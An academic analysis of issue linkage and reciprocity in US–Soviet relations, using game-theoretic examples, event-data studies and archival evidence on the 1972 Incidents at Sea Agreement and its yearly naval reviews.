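Suppose two governments have separate agreements on issues A and B, and a side that cheats on either one loses that agreement's benefits in every later period. If each period counts 0.8 times as much as the one before it (*w* = 0.8), all later periods together count 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 4, times as much as the current one.

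On issue A, a side that cheats gains 2 at once and loses 3 in each later period. The future loss is 4 × 3 = 12, which is more than the gain, so neither side cheats. On issue B, a side that cheats gains 15 and loses 2 in each later period. The future loss is only 8, so an agreement on B alone fails.

Now suppose the governments agree that cheating on either issue will end cooperation on both. A side that intends to cheat might as well cheat on both, since it will lose both anyway. It would gain 2 + 15 = 17 and lose 12 + 8 = 20, so both agreements hold. By linking the issues, the governments can keep an agreement on B that would fail by itself.

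Then a crisis raises the gain from cheating on B to 21. The total gain from cheating is now 23, which is more than 20, so the linked deal collapses, including the part covering A. A separate agreement on A would have survived, because nothing about A has changed.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Future loss | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| B alone | 15 | 8 | No |
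| A and B linked | 17 | 20 | Yes |
| A and B linked, in a crisis | 23 | 20 | No |
| A alone, in a crisis | 2 | 12 | Yes |

Merely expecting a crisis can do the same damage. If both sides think a crisis might permanently end the linked deal, they expect fewer future benefits from it. In this example, if the chance of such a crisis is more than about 3.4 per cent in each period, the expected future loss falls below 17 and the deal fails while relations are still calm. The United States and the Soviet Union had a serious crisis every few years.

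The idea of pooling punishments in this way comes from research on competing firms. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) worked out when firms that meet in several markets can collude more easily than firms that meet in only one. Firms with more than enough power to punish cheating in one market can use the surplus to support collusion in another. Neubauer (1999) explains that pooling makes no difference if the firms and markets are identical, because there is then no surplus to move. By the same reasoning, linking two equally fragile agreements would not strengthen either one.

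McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, extended Axelrod's analysis to two players in several prisoner's dilemmas at once. He showed that linking the games can make cooperation rational in games where it would not be rational if each were played separately. This result gives diplomats good reason to tie a difficult agreement to an easy one.

Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, studied links between a government's dealings at home and abroad, as well as links between issues. Linking the two levels can let strong incentives to cooperate at one make up for weak incentives at the other, but a breach at either can then end cooperation at both. She also identified conditions under which a government does better by keeping the two levels separate.

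Noise makes linkage even riskier. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrated this with two markets that each have a 1/4 chance of a bad result nobody caused. If the firms treat the markets separately, collusion survives in both with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16 and in neither with probability 1/16. If a bad result in either market ends collusion in both, it survives in both with probability 9/16 and in neither with probability 7/16, because collusion can no longer fail in just one market.

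Thomas found that linkage can still work under noise if firms use a better rule, punishing mildly when one market does badly and severely when both do. But he also found that linking a market in which firms see everything to a very noisy one can do more harm than good, because frequent false alarms in the second disrupt the first. By the same reasoning, it would have been unwise to tie the naval agreement to an issue on which neither government could tell whether the other was cheating.

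International trade law restricts linkage. A country that wins a dispute at the World Trade Organization must normally try to retaliate in the same sector of trade before turning to others. Chisik and Onder (2017), in *Does Limited Punishment Limit the Scope for Cross-Retaliation?*, analyse this rule together with a limit on the size of the retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union had no court to enforce a similar rule, so keeping issues separate depended on their own restraint.

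Tit-for-tat predicts that an agreement will be insulated from other disputes only if both sides treat each issue separately, answering a breach of the naval rules at sea and an invasion in some other area. The two sides did not do this consistently. After the invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, but the naval review lost only its outings. After martial law in Poland, Reagan let technical agreements unrelated to Poland lapse. The strategy does not determine which issues governments will treat separately, so the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the technical nature of the work or the agency in charge of it.

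## Reciprocity in counts of US–Soviet actions

Since the 1960s, political scientists have turned news reports of US and Soviet actions into numbers and looked for signs that each government was responding to the other. Researchers can also check whether each government responded on the same issue or let a dispute over one issue affect how it acted on another.

### From news reports to numbers

Most of this research uses two collections of event data. The original Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB) covers 1948 to 1978, and the World Events Interaction Survey (WEIS) starts in 1966. For each reported act, a coder records the date, the acting government, its target and the type of act. COPDAB ranks acts on a 15-point scale from cooperative to hostile and records the issue. WEIS sorts acts into categories, and researchers then decide how many points each category is worth.

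Here are three invented entries for Soviet acts towards the United States in one month, scored from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative):

| Date | Report | Issue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Moscow agrees to a scientific exchange | Scientific | +6 |
| 11 May | A Soviet minister denounces American policy | Political | −3 |
| 20 May | A Soviet aircraft flies low over an American ship | Military | −5 |

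The scores add up to −2, which is Soviet net cooperation for May. Repeating the calculation for every month produces a Soviet series, and coding American acts the same way produces an American one.

A lagged regression then tests whether last month's American behaviour helps to predict this month's Soviet behaviour, once last month's Soviet behaviour is taken into account:

*S*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *S*ₜ₋₁ + *c* × *U*ₜ₋₁ + error

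*S* is Soviet net cooperation, *U* is American net cooperation and *t* is the month. The coefficient *b* measures inertia, or how far Soviet behaviour repeats itself, and *c* measures reciprocity.

Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2. If the Soviet score for May is −2 and the American score is −10, the predicted Soviet score for June is −1 − 2 = −3. American hostility accounts for 2 of those 3 points. Inertia carries half of this response into each following month, adding 1 point in July, 0.5 in August and so on. If the Americans do not react in turn, the total response approaches 4 points, or two-fifths of the hostility the Soviets received in May.

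Strict tit-for-tat would make *b* equal to 0 and *c* equal to 1. A government that only repeated its own past behaviour would have a large *b* and a *c* of 0. But a positive *c* does not prove that one side was answering the other. If a war in the Middle East angered Washington in May and Moscow in June, *c* could be positive even though both were reacting only to the war.

### Dixon's test of insulation

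In 1986, the political scientist William Dixon tested two models of superpower reciprocity. The first was the "multiple symmetry" model, which Triska and Finley proposed in *Soviet–American Relations* (1965). In this model, a government answers a military act with a military act and a political act with a political one. The second was Dean Pruitt's issue-linkage model, in which the answer can come on any issue.

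In simplified form, the test for American military behaviour is:

US military = *a* + *b*₁(Soviet military) + *b*₂(Soviet political) + *b*₃(Soviet cultural)

Multiple symmetry predicts that only *b*₁ will be clearly above zero. If *b*₂ or *b*₃ is also clearly above zero, American military behaviour is responding to Soviet conduct on other issues and is to that extent poorly insulated from them.

Each government may react to the other within the same period, which makes it hard to separate provocation from response. Dixon therefore used two-stage least squares, a method that first predicts one side's behaviour from other variables and then uses that prediction in place of the actual figure.

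Using COPDAB, he found a mixture of the two patterns. According to Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, both governments strongly tended to answer political acts with political acts. For the United States, however, issue linkage explained more on military and cultural matters. President Carter later linked issues in this way when he responded to an invasion with a cultural act, the boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

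Dixon's result supports specific reciprocity in political exchanges, but it makes the Incidents at Sea Agreement harder to explain that way, because the agreement was military and American military behaviour was comparatively open to influence from other issues. If naval safety had been typical of that behaviour, the Americans might have disrupted it heavily after the invasion of Afghanistan. They did bring Afghanistan into the 1980 naval review, but they cut only the outings. The agreement therefore seems to have been better insulated from other issues than American military conduct in general. This is more likely due to something that set it apart from other military business, such as its technical content or the Navy's control of it, than to a general American habit of keeping issues separate.

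This inference is tentative. The original COPDAB series covers 31 years and ends in 1978, before the invasion. The naval agreement was in force for fewer than seven of those years. The military category also combines very different acts, so the average may not describe any one of them well.

Research on trade also found effects across issues. *Conflict and Interdependence* reported that more trade between the United States and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, was associated with less conflict, and that trade reduced the Pact's hostility more than America's. It tested the explanation that governments restrain themselves to protect the benefits of trade. If so, governments would have a reason to link trade to other issues, because a side that depends less on the trade can use it as leverage.

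### Routine and response

Event data can also test the claim in Allison's organisational model that a government will mostly do what it did before. Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) studied the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about forty years. It used vector autoregression, which estimates several lagged equations together, one for each government's behaviour towards each of the others.

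The United States, the Soviet Union and China each tended to continue their own past behavior and to respond in kind to the others. None regularly became more cooperative after being treated with hostility. The United States reciprocated more strongly than the Soviet Union overall, but over the period US responses became less consistent and Soviet responses became more consistent. US actions also affected Soviet–Chinese relations, and the Soviet Union and China became more hostile to each other as each cooperated more with the United States.

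Some scholars had argued that governments anticipate their rivals' usual behaviour and so change course only when surprised. Economists call such forecasts rational expectations. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, replied that earlier studies had measurement and specification errors and mostly left out China. After correcting these problems, they described the three powers' behaviour as "a relatively stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity".

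That conclusion rules out the extreme version of either theory. It is weaker evidence for bureaucratic politics than the word "routine" suggests, because inertia can have other causes. A president who distrusts Moscow in May will probably still distrust it in June, so his government's behaviour will look repetitive even if he controls every agency.

Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* (1993), extended COPDAB to 1989 and published estimates for all 504 months. Soviet net cooperation was 0.24 points higher for each additional point of American net cooperation in the same month. Soviet behaviour not explained by American behaviour tended to persist, with coefficients of 0.28 after one month and 0.31 after two. This looks much more like partial reciprocity with inertia than strict tit-for-tat.

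They also found that Soviet net cooperation rose by about 35 points when Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and stayed higher. Soviet cooperation rose by only 0.24 points for each one-point improvement in American behaviour, so American behaviour would have had to improve by 145 points to produce the same change. This fits Krasner's view that leaders can override routine. Reagan's inauguration, however, had no significant effect on American behaviour, because the main turn towards hostility had already come under Carter.

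The link between the two countries' behaviour also varied by presidency. The same-month coefficient was 0.56 under Truman, 0.03 under Johnson, 0.11 under Carter and 0.46 under Reagan, and the Johnson and Carter figures were statistically indistinguishable from zero. American behaviour in the previous month had a clear effect only under Reagan. The naval agreement lasted through the Carter and Reagan presidencies, so it does not seem to have required close reciprocity in the relationship as a whole.

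Weak responses may still be enough to support cooperation. In later work on the United States and China, Goldstein again found strong inertia and responses smaller than the acts that prompted them. His formal model showed that limited reciprocity works nearly as well as full reciprocity if both governments care enough about the future. But reciprocity alone may not improve relations. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with sustained conflict, but found that reciprocity did not predict whether long-term cooperation would grow.

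### Norms and tolerance

In 1990, Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward challenged the evidence for short-term reciprocity. They found that the behaviour of the United States, the Soviet Union and China depended mainly on each government's own past behaviour, and that relations between them returned to their usual level after a crisis.

Suppose Soviet behaviour tends to return to a score of −5, and a crisis pushes it down to −25. If half the gap closes each month, the next three monthly scores are −15, −10 and −7.5. Soviet hostility falls even if the Americans offer nothing. A risk-reduction arrangement might then need only to survive the worst months.

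In 1992 Ward and Rajmaira analysed data for 1948 to 1988, allowing the strength of each side's memory and reactions to change over time. They found that cooperation had increased and hostility had levelled off since 1985. In their account, norms set broad limits within which the governments reacted to each other. This is closer to diffuse reciprocity than to tit-for-tat, and it gives some support to regime theory.

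However, in these studies "norm" means a usual pattern of behaviour, which researchers infer from the behaviour itself, whereas Krasner's norms are rights and obligations. Two governments could return to the same level of hostility every year without either feeling obliged to. Haggard and Simmons's warning about circular explanations therefore applies to these studies too.

Patchen and Boqumil, in *Comparative Reciprocity during the Cold War*, tested a different rule of reciprocity, in which each government compares its own recent behaviour with its rival's. Under this rule, a government that had scored −2 while its rival scored −6 would become more hostile, but one that had also scored −6 would have no reason to change. They found that the superpowers often behaved this way. Such comparisons could make a small arrangement vulnerable, because a government that felt it had been too generous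 overall might cooperate less at sea.

In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Lebovic (2003) re-analysed COPDAB and WEIS to estimate how much hostility each superpower would accept before it was likely to retaliate. As Crescenzi and colleagues summarise the results, the United States tolerated more than the Soviet Union, and both tolerated more after earlier cooperation, but their periods of high tolerance rarely coincided. Players in the Harvard experiment were similarly lenient towards partners they had been cooperating with. If this also held within single issues, years of orderly naval reviews would have made each navy slower to retaliate after a bad incident.

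### What the counts miss

News reports are a poor source for an arrangement whose managers avoided publicity. The 1979–89 update to COPDAB relied on the *New York Times* index and *Keesing's Contemporary Archives*, a digest of world news. It would probably include a public denunciation of the Soviet navy but might miss a naval review that officers kept away from the press. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that COPDAB's coding scheme gives little weight to tacit bargaining.

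The COPDAB and WEIS datasets also differ. Their monthly figures for Soviet behaviour from 1966 to 1989 have a correlation of only 0.45, so one series accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. A researcher could reach a different conclusion about reciprocity by changing datasets.

A total can hide what happened on separate issues. In the invented entries above, May's score would still be −2 if the scientific exchange and the low pass were replaced by one minor friendly gesture scored +1. For US–China relations in 2001, *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (Fan, Wo and Xiang, 2025) scores the Hainan incident, which led to the detention of an American aircrew, at −8.5 and China's entry into the World Trade Organization at +8.0. These two major events add up to only −0.5. Most of the studies above use such totals and so cannot show whether one issue was insulated from another,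 which is why Dixon's separate series are so useful.

Results also depend on the unit of time. If Moscow usually replied within two weeks, most replies would fall in the same month as the American act, and a test using the previous month's behaviour would miss them. This may be why Schneider and colleagues found a lagged effect only under Reagan. Yearly totals would hide the order of events even more. A one-month lag would also miss a complaint that a navy saved for the annual review, perhaps eleven months after the incident.

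Newer datasets solve some of these problems. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015) uses monthly data that computers coded from news reports for the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, and it separates words from deeds. American and Chinese verbal cooperation followed similar patterns, while one side or the other usually drove verbal conflict. Material cooperation was much rarer, so there is less evidence about whether governments reciprocate it.

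Fan (2025), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, had a language model compile 373,020 important events from 1960 to 2024. The dataset averages three events for a pair of countries in a year with a documented development, compared with 4,083 in GDELT, a large machine-coded database. In years of documented conflict, the average score falls by 1.47 points in Fan's data but by only 0.12 in GDELT, where routine reports dilute the signal. Fan built the dataset to study economic growth, so it does not yet provide a new test of reciprocity. However, its US–Russian scores for 2014 to 2024 are the lowest in the series, which casts doubt on a prediction in *Three-Way Street* that the great powers would not return to major hostility.

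A focus on important events also makes routine cooperation harder to see. Fan's data include nine US–Soviet events for 1972, all cooperative, among them the signing of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, with a score of +8.0. But the weight of past events falls by 30 per cent a year, so by 1980 the signing counts for less than 6 per cent as much as a new event. The naval review held in May 1980 was probably too routine to count as an event.

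## Archival evidence on the Incidents at Sea talks

American government papers and officers' memories help explain why the yearly naval review went ahead in some bad years and failed in another, which event data cannot show. Most of what scholars know comes from Winkler, who combined declassified files with interviews. Jared Morgan McKinney, in *Book Reviews* (2019), calls him the leading scholar of the Incidents at Sea Agreement but criticises his history as one-sided. Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American participant but used virtually no Russian sources. The evidence is therefore much stronger on American decisions than on Soviet aims.

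### Why Moscow agreed to talk

The United States proposed talks on 16 April 1968, and the Soviet government ignored the offer even after one of its aircraft crashed near the carrier USS *Essex* the following month. On 10 November 1970 Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, the senior American diplomat then in Moscow, that "competent organs" were now ready to meet. Winkler examined this change of mind in a paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

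Klosson made two guesses at the time. The first was a collision the previous evening between a Soviet destroyer and the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean, which killed men aboard the destroyer. The second was that the Soviets were about to release an American general, Edward Scherrer, whose plane had landed in Soviet Armenia by mistake during a storm, and they may have wanted to make a friendly gesture involving the military. Winkler rejects the collision as an explanation because no government bureaucracy reacts overnight. He thinks the Scherrer affair explains only the timing.

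He thinks the Soviets were more likely motivated by their navy's rapid growth. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, an American delegate, Captain Robert Congdon, met a young Soviet commander whose hands were shaking. A senior Soviet captain took Congdon aside and explained that the navy had given its new missile cruisers to men in their early thirties who had trained on the new weapons, rather than retrain older officers from coastal craft. Some of the young men lacked maturity and ship-handling skill, so the navy wanted controls.

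Congdon was paraphrasing this conversation two decades later, but his account is consistent with the Soviet negotiating position. The Soviets were pressing for fixed minimum distances at the time, and a nervous captain can keep to a set distance more easily than he can judge what "well clear" means. The Americans refused because fixed distances would have hindered their intelligence gathering and might have set a precedent for talks on the law of the sea. American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal had probably been benign.

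A worry about young captains fits Nye's account of learning about control problems. It better explains why the Soviets signed the agreement than why they stayed in it, because a commander who was 32 in 1971 was 46 by 1985, and by then the navy had plenty of experienced officers to choose from.

Moscow was also concerned about its merchant fleet. The fleet's capacity had grown from about 2 million tons in 1945 to more than 13 million by the early 1970s, and Western navies could easily threaten it. Admiral Gorshkov complained that American warplanes shadowed cargo ships to intimidate them. The May 1973 protocol on non-military ships, which came out of the first yearly review, is firmer evidence of this concern than a recollection. But it also shows that Moscow had been willing to sign the main agreement a year earlier without protection for these ships.

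Winkler also suggests that the Soviet navy wanted prestige. It ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and the agreement made it the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. When the American delegation arrived in October 1971, the Soviet hosts picked them up in Zil limousines and promised that the usual obstacles for foreign visitors would not apply because the navy was running the visit. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, thought the Soviet navy also benefited internationally, because the agreement obliged the US Navy to treat a weaker fleet as an equal.

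Winkler's account of the first two reviews suggests how closely the Soviets watched such treatment. In 1973 their delegation reached Washington without its luggage, which had missed a connection in New York. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his Soviet counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev apparently took this for honesty and praised Weinel for it throughout the visit. When Weinel flew to Moscow a year later, members of the reception party timed the delivery of his bags at a little over four minutes.

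Soviet officers' desire for prestige is the best evidence that bureaucratic politics played a role on the Soviet side. Unlike the inexperience of young captains, that desire did not fade with time. It also implies that Soviet officers would object most to losing the signs of equal treatment.

Winkler adds that neither government wanted damaged ships or an accidental war, but that fear alone cannot explain Moscow's change of mind. A Soviet destroyer collided with the USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on 10 May 1967, and another hit the same ship the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested letting the Navy open fire in such cases. The danger was plain to both governments, yet Moscow left the American proposal unanswered for two and a half years.

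### The attempt to postpone the 1980 review

After the invasion of Afghanistan, officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense considered postponing the review planned for Moscow on 12 May 1980, or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. The alleged Soviet violations around the *Harlan County* in April then gave the US Navy its own reason for delay. According to Winkler, the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Thomas Hayward, began to consider postponing the meeting. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley wrote to David McGiffert, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, recommending that McGiffert's office approve a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one. That would have moved the review to August.

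M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing the review meeting. The Soviets might claim that a delay put the United States in breach of the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate it. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations, so the *Harlan County* incidents were a reason to hold it. The postponement was never approved, and two weeks after Foley's letter the American delegation was in Moscow discussing the incidents.

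The Navy's chief was thinking about interrupting the Navy's own agreement, and the civilian office that could have let him do so did not. Bureaucratic politics would instead predict that the Navy would defend the agreement against angry civilians. A supporter of the theory could reply that Foley was only preparing an option, or that admirals had good institutional reasons to resent the harassment of one of their ships. But a theory that can explain both the Navy defending the review and the Navy wanting to delay it predicts little. Allison's idea of routine fits better, because the meeting was already scheduled and anyone who wanted to change the date needed permission.

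Cifrino's reasoning was very close to Keohane's. He saw that the two governments had already done the work of negotiating the agreement and might have to do it again, and he valued the review as a way to deal with violations. His argument also bears on the dispute between realists and regime theorists, because he worried about losing the agreement itself as well as about the next encounter at sea.

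However, Winkler paraphrases the argument, and "won the day" is his own judgement of Cifrino's logic. McGiffert may have had other reasons for withholding approval. A reply from him to Foley, or a note of a conversation between them, would be better evidence of his reasons.

The two proposals for delay also reflected different kinds of reciprocity. The defence officials were responding to the invasion of Afghanistan (issue linkage), while the Navy was responding to alleged breaches at sea (specific reciprocity). Tit-for-tat might therefore have supported a postponement on the Navy's grounds but not on the defence officials'. The Americans instead went to Moscow and complained in person, which was more like the behaviour of the lenient players in the Harvard experiment.

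### Going ahead in 1981

In the spring of 1981 the Reagan administration, which had come to office promising a harder line towards Moscow, had to decide whether to invite the Soviets to talks. Officials settled the question in memoranda now in the Reagan Library's *Navy* file. On 17 April L. Paul Bremer, the State Department's executive secretary, told Richard Allen, the president's national security adviser, that the department had agreed to a Pentagon proposal to invite the Soviets to Washington in mid-May.

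Bremer argued for holding the talks. He said the two navies had held them every year "whatever the climate of U.S.-Soviet relations", and that the agreement had sharply reduced dangerous incidents involving ships, gave the navies a quick way to raise problems, and had strong support in the Pentagon. He proposed the same restrictions as in 1980, when the Americans had cut the meeting from ten days to five and dropped the tour.

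Four days later Chris Shoemaker, of the National Security Council staff, advised Allen to agree. He relied on Dennis Blair, a naval officer who had followed the talks from the beginning and attended one session. Blair called them "the single standing channel of communication" between the two navies and thought cancelling them would be a mistake. In his experience the talks were short, businesslike and free of ideology, and both navies generally kept to the agreement. He also thought the Soviets valued the talks more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". Allen approved the shortened meeting.

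These papers are the strongest evidence on any of the decisions because officials wrote them at the time, for colleagues who had to act on them. But they are also advocacy, since Shoemaker wanted Allen's signature and gave him no arguments for cancelling the talks. If anyone in the administration opposed the talks, the papers don't include their reasons.

Bureaucratic politics explains this case much better than the 1980 one. The Pentagon made the proposal, the State Department supported it, and the only expert Shoemaker quoted was a naval officer. Bremer was informing the White House of a plan already under way, but Shoemaker made it a formal decision by asking Allen to approve or disapprove. An opponent therefore had a chance to stop the meeting, but only for about a month.

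Bremer's appeal to the unbroken record also fits Jervis's later suggestion about habit. By 1981, each year's meeting had become a reason for holding the next. Officials also repeated the restrictions, first introduced in response to Afghanistan, largely because they had used them the year before.

Shoemaker's own reasons for going ahead were that the talks had a rather limited scope and that it was desirable to keep up "some form of public contact with the Soviets". The first reason fits the functionalist explanation. The second was political, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the talks survived because politicians saw them as purely technical. Some officials apparently wanted the meeting partly because it was one of the few contacts left.

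Neither Bremer nor Shoemaker warned that the Soviet navy might retaliate at sea if the Americans cancelled the talks. This is weak evidence against tit-for-tat as an explanation of American thinking. The officials may have thought the danger too obvious to mention, but Shoemaker explained much else about the talks to a busy superior.

The shortened format continued after 1981. That year the Americans held the talks at a naval reserve centre in Anacostia, a less distinguished setting than the National War College, where they had hosted them in 1979. In 1982, at the first review after Poland imposed martial law, Defense Secretary Weinberger forbade the American delegation to spend a night outside Moscow. According to Winkler, the talks nevertheless remained cordial through 1983.

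The meetings also changed behaviour on both sides, if Navy Secretary Lehman's account is right. Three weeks after the 1983 review, he told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Soviets had objected to the way American fighters approached their bombers during exercises, and the US Navy changed its procedures. The American change is useful evidence for regime theory because it suggests the meetings did more than convey information. Lehman was a politician defending an agreement he was responsible for, but he had little to gain by volunteering that the Americans had given way.

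### Repair after flight 007

The search for the wreckage of flight 007 in the autumn of 1983 was a harder test, because Soviet ships were obstructing American ones during the political crisis itself. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who attended many of the reviews, remembered the interference as "a very severe challenge to the agreement". Foley had been ready to postpone the review over Soviet conduct in 1980, but in 1983, as commander of the Pacific Fleet, he relied on the agreement. He recalled the American message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets stopped.

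The administration also had a policy reason to maintain working contacts with the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's *Focus of Research and Principles of Selection for Foreign Relations, 1981–1988*, Reagan signed a directive in January 1983 that made bilateral relations one of four subjects in his Soviet policy, along with arms control, human rights and regional issues. Defenders of the naval talks could cite this directive, but its existence does not prove that anyone applied it to the talks.

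Kurth recalled that at the conciliatory review of May 1984, the Soviet officers openly discussed their conduct in the Sea of Japan. Captain Edward Melanson, another American delegate, told Winkler he thought they did so because the Soviet navy valued the agreement politically, as something that set it apart from the other services. The Americans, he said, regarded the agreement as technical.

If Melanson was right, separability was mostly an American idea. The Soviet navy protected the agreement because it helped the navy's own position, which fits the bureaucratic politics explanation. Functionalism has the same problem here as in the Barents Sea incidents, because crews who knew the rules broke them when Moscow wanted to control a search area.

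The sequence also resembles contrite tit-for-tat, except that contrition assumes an error and this harassment was probably deliberate. The American protest may not have ended the harassment. Soviet divers secretly recovered the airliner's flight recorders that autumn, as the Russian government admitted in 1992, and Moscow then had less reason to obstruct anyone else's search. Foley's and Kurth's recollections are not enough to separate the effect of the protest from that of the recovery, though Soviet orders to the ships might be. Kurth was speaking in 1991, seven years after the review, when the agreement already had a reputation as a success.

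### The break in 1985

In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, published in spring 1985, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones attributed the agreement's success largely to both navies' interest in avoiding collisions and to the professional way their officers dealt with each other, without much publicity. His explanation draws on regime theory, functionalism and bureaucratic politics. Within months, Weinberger's decision on the next review tested the part of that explanation about keeping the agreement out of politics.

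The review was due to begin in Washington that June, less than three months after a Soviet soldier killed Major Nicholson. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Soviets withdrew after learning that the meeting would include no social activities. The Americans gave them no official reason for the restriction. Weinberger later let it be known that he was protesting the killing, and said social activities were not "appropriate" when the Soviets had neither apologised nor paid compensation. He acted despite the Navy's objections and without consulting Secretary of State George Shultz or Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser.

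NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks* reported that on the weekend of Nicholson's funeral, Shultz and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had already agreed that the two countries' army commanders in Europe would meet to prevent further incidents. An editorial note to Shultz's *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* places General Glenn Otis's meeting with his Soviet counterpart on 13 April. Shultz's response brought together the armies involved in the shooting, whereas Weinberger cancelled dinners between the navies, which had nothing to do with it.

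On this account, the 1985 break is the strongest evidence for the bureaucratic politics explanation. The Navy wanted the usual programme, but its superior, Weinberger, overruled it without giving the rest of the government a chance to object. The Navy had got its way in 1981, when Allen agreed with it.

The Soviet response in 1985 also needs explaining, because Soviet officers had accepted a plainer format for several years. They were annoyed at losing the outings in 1980 but still hosted the talks, and they came to Washington in 1981. One difference is that the earlier cuts left some hospitality. Rear Admiral Robert Hilton recalled that in 1980 the Soviet navy's vice chief gave a dinner and the American ambassador gave a reception in return. Weinberger's 1985 version removed the remaining signs that the two navies were equals. The Americans had also told the Soviets in 1980 that the change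 was a response to recent events, but they gave no explanation in 1985.

Blair and Melanson both believed that the Soviet navy valued prestige most. If they were right, the navy had a good reason to tolerate a shorter trip but refuse a meeting without hosts. This explains the withdrawal better than functionalism does, but it is an inference from American opinions. Mikhail Gorbachev's new government or the defence ministry may have ordered the withdrawal for reasons unrelated to the navy's prestige.

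The American side of the story is also less well supported than the accounts of 1980 and 1981. The Los Angeles Times piece is an unsigned editorial that attacks Weinberger's decision and does not identify its sources for the Navy's protests. It dates the agreement to hold yearly talks to 1971, fourteen years earlier, when negotiations were only beginning. The writer openly speculates that Weinberger bypassed his colleagues because he expected the Soviets to withdraw. Winkler's evidence that Weinberger had personally restricted the delegation's travel in 1982 makes the main story more believable, but it does not confirm that the Navy objected in 1985. A contemporary news report citing naval officials, or Weinberger's written instructions, would confirm it.

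Neither the editorial nor Winkler's articles give a date for the talks' return or explain whether one side gave way over the social programme. McKinney describes a review the two navies held in the summer of 1988, so the talks had resumed by then. A caption to one of Winkler's articles labels the 2012 meeting the 40th annual review. Counting from 1973, that would mean the navies had not missed a year and had held the 1985 meeting late. But the caption writer may have taken the number from the agreement's 40th anniversary, which was also in 2012, and an unbroken series of reviews conflicts with Moss's account of breaks lasting several years.

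How serious the failure was depends on when the officers next met, which is uncertain. If they met a few months late, the agreement survived a clumsy insult. If they did not meet until relations improved under Gorbachev, the arrangement lost its main procedure during a crisis and recovered it only afterward, which would be strong evidence against insulation.

The 1988 review does show that frank discussion had returned. Earlier that year the United States had sent two warships through waters off the Crimean Peninsula to assert a right of innocent passage, and Soviet ships had rammed both. At the review a Soviet admiral called such operations "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American side, agreed with him and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the Soviet Union recognised the right of innocent passage, and the Americans accepted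 that they no longer needed to demonstrate it so provocatively.

The agreement did not cover the dispute the officers were discussing, because its rules applied only on the high seas. A functionalist would have advised them to avoid such a political question. Regime theorists can explain the result more easily, since years of meetings had given both sides a place to say privately what their governments could not easily say in public. But relations were already much better by 1988, so the exchange provides little evidence of how the reviews worked when relations were hostile.

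### Counting incidents

The case for studying the agreement rests partly on the claim that it reduced incidents. Bremer told the White House in 1981 that the reduction had been dramatic. Lehman said in 1983 that this part of the relationship was "getting better rather than worse", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Winkler and McKinney also describe a large fall in incidents after 1972. These accounts all describe improvement, but none gives yearly totals, and all depend on American officials or on a historian who relied mainly on American evidence.

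Winkler's book lists some 250 hostile encounters between American ships and aircraft and those of the Soviet Union or its clients, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*. The list must be a selection of the encounters that left a record or seemed important, so it cannot serve as a count. If it covers 1945 to 2016, the period in the book's title, it averages fewer than four encounters a year, yet the Americans complained of eight around the *Harlan County* in April 1980 alone.

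A good count of incidents would need a fixed definition. A collision is easy to identify, but officers can disagree about whether an aircraft flew dangerously low, and the 1972 rules may have changed what they thought worth reporting. Captains had more reason to record complaints once they knew the complaints would be reviewed, which would make the later figures look worse than the earlier ones. Officers who wanted the agreement to look successful had a reason to report fewer incidents.

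The number of encounters also matters. Suppose two fleets met 1,000 times in a year before the agreement, with 80 incidents, and 2,000 times in a later year, with 40. Incidents have halved, but the risk per encounter has fallen by three-quarters, from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. The Soviet navy was expanding in the 1970s, so incident totals alone may understate the improvement.

They may also overstate the agreement's part in it. The two navies negotiated after an unusually bad run of incidents. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports serious collisions in April 1970 and October 1971. Incidents would probably have fallen somewhat even without the agreement. Separating its effect from that recovery would require comparable figures for several years before 1967 as well as after 1972.

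In a Wilson Center talk based on American records of the negotiations, the historian Yuan Zhang argued that the agreement only changed the form confrontation took, so even a real fall in incidents would not necessarily mean less confrontation. The American refusal to accept fixed distances supports his view, because Washington wanted safer encounters without giving up close surveillance. The rammings off Crimea also support it, because they took place in waters where the agreement did not apply, so a count of its violations would leave them out.

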